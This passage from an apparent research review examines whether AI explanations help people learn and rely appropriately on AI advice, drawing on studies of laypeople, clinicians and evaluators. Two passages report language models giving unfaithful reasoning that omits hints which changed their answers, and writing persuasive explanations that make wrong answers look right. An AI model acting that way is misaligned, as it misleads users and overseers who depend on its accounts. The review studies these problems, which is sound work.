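Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance either. People followed 58% of the AI's wrong recommendations with why explanations, 58% with predicted foils, 54% with random foils and 59% with contrasts with their own choice. None of the contrastive groups differed significantly from the why group. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same cases.

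The experiment made it hard for contrastive explanations to help people catch the AI's errors. Whenever the AI was wrong, it recommended the mistake laypeople were most likely to make, and the foil was their next most likely mistake. Participants therefore read an explanation of why one wrong answer was better than another. Naming the foil also made people more likely to choose it when they rejected the AI's recommendation.

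Deciding first did not protect people in this experiment, although it had in earlier work on cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that explaining why a person's own choice is inferior may be especially persuasive. If so, the feature that makes these explanations good at correcting misconceptions could also lead people to abandon correct answers when the AI is wrong.

### Does the foil have to be the right one?

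The contrastive format alone seems to add little. People who saw random foils were right 41% of the time afterwards, only 2 points more than people who saw why explanations. The rest of the gain seems to have come from using predicted foils, which is consistent with explanations teaching by correcting likely mistakes.

But the evidence for this is weak. The difference between predicted and random foils was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). It is also hard to explain why participants whose own choices served as foils learned no more than those with predicted foils, since their foils didn't have to be guessed. They may have disliked having the AI criticise their answers. Those who had already chosen the recommended exercise also saw an ordinary why explanation, because there was no disagreement to explain.

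The prediction was fairly crude. One model represented everyone, although the 20 laypeople often disagreed. In 69% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. Buçinca and colleagues think that a model of each individual user could produce better foils and more learning.

Even people have to work out which alternative, or foil, someone has in mind when they ask why. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people short scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The question could mean "why Sally rather than Frank?", "why open it rather than leave it shut?" or "why not turn on the air conditioning?"

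One group chose the most likely meaning. Other groups predicted what could happen next before the event, judged which alternative was closest to what had happened, or judged what could have happened instead. The chosen meanings correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (r = 0.82) and least strongly with the predictions (r = 0.58). So the foil people infer depends partly on the outcome. The foils in the exercise experiment came from choices laypeople made without seeing a recommendation, but someone who has just seen one may be wondering about a different alternative.

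The experiment also covered only one task, and participants took the final test immediately, so we don't know whether the learning lasted. In that task, people could learn simple facts and reuse them, such as which exercises improve flexibility. A recruiter, by contrast, may see many explained recommendations without finding a rule that applies to the next applicant.

No group saw recommendations without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much people would have learned from the advice alone.

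### Explanations without a recommendation

An earlier study, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), found that people learned nothing measurable from contrastive explanations that came with a recommendation. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat. Three questions relied on each nutrition fact. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

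The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

learning = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

A person who goes from 50% to 67% correct has gained 17 of a possible 50 percentage points, so their learning score is 0.34. If their accuracy falls, the formula divides the loss by their initial accuracy instead.

In each experiment, participants received one form of AI help on some questions. On other questions, they answered without AI and then found out whether they were right, with or without an explanation. The table gives the average learning scores.

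| AI help | Participants | With AI help | Told only right or wrong | Explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

People gave better answers while they had any of the three forms of AI help, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced significantly more learning than telling people whether they were right. People also learned from the same explanations when they received them as feedback, so the content of the explanations was not what limited learning.

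Gajos and Mamykina think that people who have a recommendation can act on it without studying the reasons. When the AI shows only "Avocados are a significant source of fat", people have to look for the avocado and work out the answer themselves. This approach resembles Miller's evaluative AI.

The results with and without a recommendation come from separate experiments. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, but the researchers got the same results when they repeated the third experiment with volunteers. The third experiment's screen also drew more attention to the explanation, with arrows pointing to it instead of to the recommended answer.

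The AI in these experiments was always right, so the experiments do not show what happens when people are given only an explanation and it is wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than others did (0.388 versus 0.255).

### Why did contrast work in one study and not the other?

Gajos and Mamykina's explanations were contrastive only in a limited sense. People chose between two meals, so the foil was obvious, and each explanation gave only the fact that separated them. It did not name the other meal or give a reason someone might have chosen it. In the exercise experiment, by contrast, people saw a likely mistake, its advantages and the reason it was still the wrong choice.

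The exercise task also gave people more practice. They saw 14 explanations based on the same few considerations, while the nutrition task gave people help with each fact only once. Either difference could explain the results. But neither study found significant learning from AI recommendations with standard explanations.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) put contrastive explanations into a chatbot for students. They assigned 85 students to one of four versions, which the students used to learn an academic concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. One version was a standard chatbot. The contrastive version, based on Buçinca and colleagues' work, presented counterarguments and likely misconceptions. A third asked students to explain the material in their own words, and the fourth gave hints and held back the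 solution until students had tried.

On average, students learned most with hints, less with the contrastive version and least with the standard chatbot, although those who used the standard chatbot felt that they had understood a lot. With only about 21 students per version, the exact ranking is uncertain. The misconceptions also came from a general-purpose language model, not from data on the mistakes students actually make.

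Contrastive explanations have also had mixed results in studies of understanding. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper about programs that act on stored beliefs and goals, cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with why explanations, but did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system liked contrastive explanations and found them helpful for understanding the system, but reported a higher workload.

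Two earlier results are consistent with this. In Lim and colleagues' 2009 experiment, people learned less from why-not explanations than from why explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' study, giving reasons for the top two answers did not improve accuracy. Neither format was designed to correct a mistake the person was likely to make.

### When the explanation is wrong

Explanations can also teach people falsehoods. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants judged six photographs alone, then 12 under one of four conditions, then six more alone. The AI's classifications were always right, but one group saw explanations that described features of the wrong style, such as Georgian features for a building correctly labelled Art Nouveau.

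Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Help | Correct with help | Correct afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2 |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4 |
| Advice and right explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0 |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6 |

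People who had seen wrong explanations wrote significantly worse descriptions than people who had seen only the advice, which is the clearest evidence that wrong explanations harmed what people learned. But the wrong-explanation group's descriptions were not significantly worse than those of people who had seen right explanations or had no help.

Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone, but the evidence for this is weak. After the AI's help ended, people who had seen wrong explanations were 9 points less accurate than people who had seen correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.085). The group that had seen wrong explanations was still 12 points more accurate than people who had never had help.

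Once the AI was gone, accuracy fell by 22.7 points after wrong explanations and by 22.5 points after advice alone, so most of the fall the researchers point to probably reflects the loss of an adviser that was always right. With 40 people in each group and six photographs in the final test, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Participants could also open a correct description of each style while the AI was helping them, which may have limited the damage. Users who turn to an AI because they know nothing about a subject may not have a reliable description to check the AI's explanation against.

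### Can people learn from the advice itself?

In the architecture experiment, people who saw only the AI's classifications were 14 points more accurate afterwards than people without help. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a similar result for cancer diagnosis. People who had full AI assistance for 15 cases were right 87.7% of the time after they lost it, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had it. A simpler version, which highlighted nodules and estimated the chance of cancer, also helped (82.4%).

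These results conflict with the idea that a recommendation stops people from learning. One possible reason is that a correctly labelled image works as an example. Someone who sees several buildings labelled Art Deco can begin to recognise the style without reading an explanation. If the AI is unreliable, people may learn its mistakes in the same way.

Solving a problem step by step may require more practice. In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people could ask an assistant based on GPT-5 for help with 11 fraction problems, while 318 worked alone. Both groups then solved three more problems without help. AI assistance made people worse at working independently. An assistant that supplies the answer also removes the practice of working it out.

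*Designing Against Deskilling* (September 2026) found that access to a language model had no significant effect on later unaided performance. People who received metacognitive feedback, which is feedback about their own thinking, did better in the later test and left fewer of the learning problems to the AI. Rewarding effort did not significantly change either result.

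## Do explanations help doctors?

In some experiments, explanations have made doctors more accurate, mainly because the doctors accepted more of the AI's correct advice. Explanations have not reliably helped doctors reject wrong advice, even when the explanations showed that the AI had relied on something irrelevant.

Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. A doctor could use medical knowledge to recognize a bad reason for an AI's decision. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. They died less often in its training data only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care for especially aggressive treatment. A doctor should know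 that asthma makes no medical sense as a reason for a low risk score, though a layperson might accept it.

*Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) describes a similar shortcut. A model that diagnosed heart failure from X-rays focused on pacemakers, so it might do badly on heart failure patients who don't have one. The researchers suggested that clinicians might recognise such shortcuts and discount the model's output, and five of them later helped test this.

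### A biased model with visible faults

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

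The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The AI's predictions came with heatmaps (saliency maps) of the X-ray for 226 clinicians and without them for the other 231.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated any patient aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

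| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps did not clearly offset the harm of the biased model. Clinicians who saw them were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only the biased predictions, but the confidence interval for that difference was −2.7 to 7.2. Even at the top of that range, more than a third of the harm would remain. With the standard model, heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 points, and a rough calculation from the intervals suggests that this could also be due to chance.

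The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that the biased predictions harmed diagnosis mainly by lowering specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Sarah Jabbour told the outlet that the team had made the faults obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the model.

To see the fault in such a heatmap, a clinician must notice that the bright area is bone, then work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. The fault in the asthma example is easier to see because the bad reason is already in words. The experiment is therefore better evidence about heatmaps than about explanations that state a reason a doctor can judge directly.

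### Radiologists and factory workers

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found a clearer benefit from heatmaps. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. The radiologists were randomly assigned to see either an AI score alone or the score with a heatmap. A low score meant the AI suspected a lesion. In a parallel experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects.

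| Measure | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Right advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lesions (or defects) people found and the share of healthy images (or sound products) they cleared. It rose by 4.7 percentage points among radiologists (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3) and by 7.7 among factory workers (3.3 to 12.0).

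Only the factory workers got better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The paper's discussion attributes its results in general to both improvements, but radiologists with heatmaps rejected less of the wrong advice. That drop is uncertain because the AI's reported error rates imply it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays.

A factory worker who knows what a circuit board should look like can quickly check a highlighted spot, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may still be ambiguous after a close look. Ease of checking may matter more than expertise here, since heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit boards to laypeople.

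The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so they improved only by raising fewer false alarms. The figures imply that they judged about 71% of all the X-rays correctly without heatmaps and 79% with them. They would have judged 90% correctly by following every AI recommendation, but the AI missed the lesions in two of the seven X-rays that had them. Counting correct answers gives missed lesions and false alarms equal weight, although a radiologist may reasonably accept more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer.

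### Step-by-step reasons for a diagnosis

Doctors might find written reasons easier to judge than heatmaps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

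Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its plain diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%), so better advice may account for much of the gain. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

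The step-by-step reasoning also didn't clearly help radiologists spot mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. With the list of five, they followed its wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the format.

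### Why counts of positive studies look better

Reviews of medical studies give a more favourable impression. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34.

Many of those 34 studies may not have isolated the effect of explanations, because the baseline could be either AI without explanations or no AI at all. The review's main text does not give the number of studies that had an advice-only condition. One of the positive results comes from a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction accounted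 for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and adding the heatmap made no significant difference. When neurosurgeons changed a decision because of the heatmap, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

Two other experiments in the review compared explanations with advice alone and found no benefit. Heatmaps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists, and more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer. In a fourth experiment, with only ten clinicians, showing evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy over the usual single prediction.

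Even with the right comparison group, counting positive studies doesn't measure the size of the effect, because the count leaves out how large each effect was and how precisely the study measured it. Suppose two studies of 10 doctors each find a gain of 2 points, and a study of 200 doctors finds a loss of 2 points. Two of the three studies are positive, but the average weighted by the number of doctors is a loss of about 1.6 points. In the imaging review, 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 as having a high risk of bias.

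They also found that only six studies directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two had positive results, and both used designs meant to make clinicians think harder, such as presenting contrasting explanations. In another, clinicians followed 86% of predictions even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones.

Doctors may not study an explanation more closely when they most need to. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to open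 an explanation only after disagreeing with the AI.

Two broader reviews found more mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Explanations improved performance in five of these studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies of explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. Of these, 38 found benefits and 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led to overreliance, so at least seven found both.

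### When explanations raise or lower clinicians' trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five and did not change significantly in three. In the other two, it rose or fell depending on the explanation. Clear, short explanations relevant to clinical work tended to raise trust, while complicated or contradictory ones could lower it.

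The counts make this evidence look stronger than it is. The largest study, a survey of 295 doctors in Taiwan, found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more willing to trust it, which is only a correlation between two opinions. Another of the ten studies had two participants.

One of the studies, by Naiseh and colleagues, also found that 41 doctors and pharmacists were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. In earlier interviews, the same team found that some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, and others used explanations to confirm what they already thought.

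A fall in trust can be a good result when the AI's advice is wrong. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI or their understanding of it.

### Novices and specialists

Explanations of correct advice may help doctors most when they are not specialists in the task. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with doctors in internal and emergency medicine. All received a correct diagnosis for each chest X-ray, with or without a mark showing where the problem was. Accuracy was 5.66% higher with the marks among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and 3.41% higher among the radiologists (p = 0.120).

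These two gains are too similar to show that the groups differ. The advice was always right, so the experiment also can't show whether the marks would have helped non-radiologists notice mistakes in it.

Other studies suggest that expertise helps people resist wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions. Laypeople showed more automation bias when they saw explanations, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two more studies in which experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts. Lee and Chew's small study of therapists, described earlier, fits this pattern.

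Experts can still misuse explanations. In one study cited by Jackson and colleagues, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. In another, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. A senior nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. Junior staff may well learn more from explanations, but they are also less able to recognise a bad one.

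### When the AI is much better than the doctor

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for doctors to improve on its advice. It would be hard, for example, if the AI were right in 83% of a set of very hard cases and doctors working without it were right in 36%.

In 100 such cases, a doctor reviews 83 right diagnoses and 17 wrong ones. Suppose also that after rejecting a wrong diagnosis, the doctor finds the right one 36% of the time. This is probably an overestimate, since the AI got these cases wrong.

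| Diagnoses the doctor rejects | Correct final diagnoses (of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| All 17 wrong ones and no right ones | 83 + 6 = 89 |
| 10 wrong ones and 10 right ones | 73 + 4 = 77 |

In the last row, half of the diagnoses the doctor rejects are wrong, yet the doctor does worse than the AI alone. Rejecting a right diagnosis always loses one correct answer, while rejecting a wrong one gains only 0.36 on average. To do better than the AI alone, the doctor must reject almost three wrong diagnoses for every right one, although the AI's right diagnoses are nearly five times as common as its wrong ones.

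Doctors often keep their own answers when they should change them. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a 2025 experiment with dermatologists. In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of these (10%). In another 569 decisions, they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 487 (86%). Across both groups, they ended up right 32% of the time. Always following the AI would have made them right 71% of the time.

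An explanation that simply made those dermatologists more willing to agree with the AI would have improved their accuracy, but it would also have made them more likely to accept its errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows how large that trade-off can be. Physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they switched to right answers 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But they kept their own right answers against wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change.

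If the AI is usually right, a useful explanation has to direct the doctor's attention to the few cases where it is wrong. Doctors may be best placed to find errors caused by missing information. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* notes that clinicians know about patients' complaints and examination findings that a model may never receive. An explanation that listed the findings behind a diagnosis could show a doctor that an important one was missing, even if the doctor could not have made the diagnosis alone.

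## Do written explanations from language models help people judge the answers?

Written explanations from language models often make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, but they don't reliably make people more accurate. In a 2026 experiment on logic problems, students did much better with written explanations than with the answers alone. But when people screened innovation proposals, a recommendation alone improved their decisions, and adding written reasons didn't improve them further.

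### An argument for an answer

Feature attributions measure how much each input affected a model's output, such as how much an applicant's debt changed a loan score. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. If a loan officer asks why it recommends refusal, it produces an argument for refusal, which may mention debt because the debt affected the recommendation or only because such arguments usually mention debt.

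The reasons may also come after the answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues told the language model GPT-4o to predict whether a student would pass a class and then explain its prediction, so the reasons played no part in producing it.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In these cases, a user who read the reasoning would usually not have learned why the model chose its answer, although the experiment tested only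 one kind of omission.

An explanation like this can still be useful if the reader can check it, as Fok and Weld argued about paths through mazes. But *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that when researchers asked language models to explain wrong answers, the explanations made those answers look right to both people and other language models. The models often reframed the question or presented only the details that supported the wrong answer.

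Language models can also write explanations from measured feature attributions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned SHAP scores into short stories. People found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases and understood the original model's reasoning much better, but the stories did not change how often they agreed with the AI.

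### What a wrong answer does on its own

An AI's answer can make people much more confident even without an explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. Some participants could see the model's brief answers, others worked alone, and all could say they didn't know.

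Only one of the five experiments, with 812 people, measured confidence. In half of its conditions, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Measure | No money at stake: no AI | No money at stake: AI available | Money at stake: no AI | Money at stake: AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
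| "I don't know" and similar | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |

With money at stake, access to the AI nearly doubled people's confidence and halved their accuracy. Confidence rose to about two and a half times its no-AI level when no money was at stake. The drop in "I don't know" answers can explain only a little of that rise, because even if everyone who declined to answer had reported zero confidence, average confidence in the remaining answers without AI would have been only about 36.

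Without an advice-only condition, researchers could mistake a rise in confidence like this for an effect of persuasive writing. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test advice with added explanations, so their results don't show whether explanations would have raised confidence further.

Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. Those with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those without, and got more answers right. They would still have done better without the AI. Based on the averages, people with access to it lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without access.

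In a later experiment where the AI's answers appeared automatically, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake. All these results come from an AI that was nearly always wrong about obscure facts, so people may react differently to one that is usually right.

### Plain and persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues did include an advice-only condition. They recruited 320 people through Prolific to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one. GPT-4o was right in about three-quarters of the income cases and two-thirds of the student cases.

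One group saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, partly to discourage people from skipping it.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. Telling a model to avoid persuasive language is therefore not enough to prevent overreliance. Reliance tapered off with the extreme version, although the researchers had expected it to keep rising as the explanations became more persuasive. The extreme version's exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

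People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, explanations appeared to narrow this gap, because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. That would explain why accuracy did not rise even though the AI was usually right. People also took longer to decide when they saw extremely persuasive explanations, measured from when the whole explanation had appeared.

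### Visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus (2026), reports three experiments with university students, most in their twenties. All had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and were paid for each correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completed a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap, and could change their answer each time. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last step.

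That rise was small, and some of it may have come from having more time to think, because nobody looked at a puzzle a third time without seeing an explanation.

The AI's answer alone did not raise confidence here, unlike in the film experiment. One likely reason is that the students had already committed to an answer, and the AI often disagreed with it. The researchers ended each block of puzzles after four disagreements. People may feel they know the answer when the AI answers a question they can't, but they have a reason for doubt when it contradicts an answer they already gave.

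The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time (13 of 80 cases), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for students who saw the AI's estimated probability for each possible answer. Each group had 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers. The four AI groups did not differ significantly on this measure (p = 0.055), so the result is suggestive at best.

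The conditions also differed in more than format. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a network trained specifically on this type of puzzle. To keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, the researchers chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each condition, so the mistakes in one set may have been easier to correct than those in the other.

The paper's first version made a stronger claim. It was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and its abstract stated that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In August 2026, Cohen and colleagues retitled the paper and replaced that claim, concluding instead that the best form of help depends on the task. The revised conclusion fits their data better, mainly because of the third experiment.

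### Logic problems

In the third experiment, 80 students each answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. The table shows how each group of 20 did. "Wrong answers corrected" counts only cases in which the student also found the right answer.

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
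| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group. They were 24 points more accurate than students who saw only its answers, accepting more right answers and correcting more wrong ones. The evidence for better correction is a little less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for correction and overall accuracy, and one of the two may be a copying error.

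This was also the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. That does not establish complementary performance, because no group worked without AI.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit logic problems because both are in words. A student can check a claim about an argument against the argument itself, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes.

Another possible reason is that the two models received different instructions. The researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice for the puzzles, but asked ChatGPT to write a sentence or two about each of the four answers for the logic problems, so a student who received a wrong recommendation could also read about the right answer. The researchers did not test explanations of the recommended answer alone on the logic problems, so we don't know how much this mattered.

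Probabilities may have helped less with logic because ChatGPT often gave very high ones to wrong answers. On the visual puzzles, students did not fully use the information in the probabilities. Their accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its highest probability was more than 10 points above the second highest, and otherwise given the same answer as they did. This benchmark is calculated from the students' existing responses and does not test how people would behave if an interface followed the rule.

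### Screening proposals

Unlike puzzles, which have a right answer, many decisions at work depend on judgement. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions with MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 real proposals for improving access to healthcare. Seventy-two of the evaluators were experts, meaning they already worked with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers.

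Evaluators decided whether each proposal should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-reject recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and written reasons. Because the recommendations were identical, this experiment isolates the effect of the reasons better than the visual puzzle experiment.

Evaluators who had either form of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on an objective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation equally often with or without written reasons. When the criterion was subjective, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with reasons than without. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. One interpretation is that evaluators could check a factual criterion themselves but had no firm way to check a well-written opinion.

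The researchers also compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. TECHNIS, a research group on innovation, published a summary of the experiment for a November 2026 talk. According to this summary, recommendations without reasons improved decisions by this standard, but recommendations with reasons did not, even though evaluators followed them more often.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same experiment, analysed 3,002 decisions and reported that AI recommendations were better than no AI, both with and without written reasons. In both accounts, adding reasons did not improve on the bare recommendation, but the accounts differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI.

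The written reasons mostly made people follow recommendations to reject, so evaluators turned down more proposals that the expert panel would have passed. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 100 proposals and the panel agrees about 75 of them.

| What evaluators see | Weak proposals rejected (of 75) | Good proposals rejected (of 25) | Decisions that match the panel |
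|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 | 12 | 60 + 13 = 73 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 67 | 19 | 67 + 6 = 73 |

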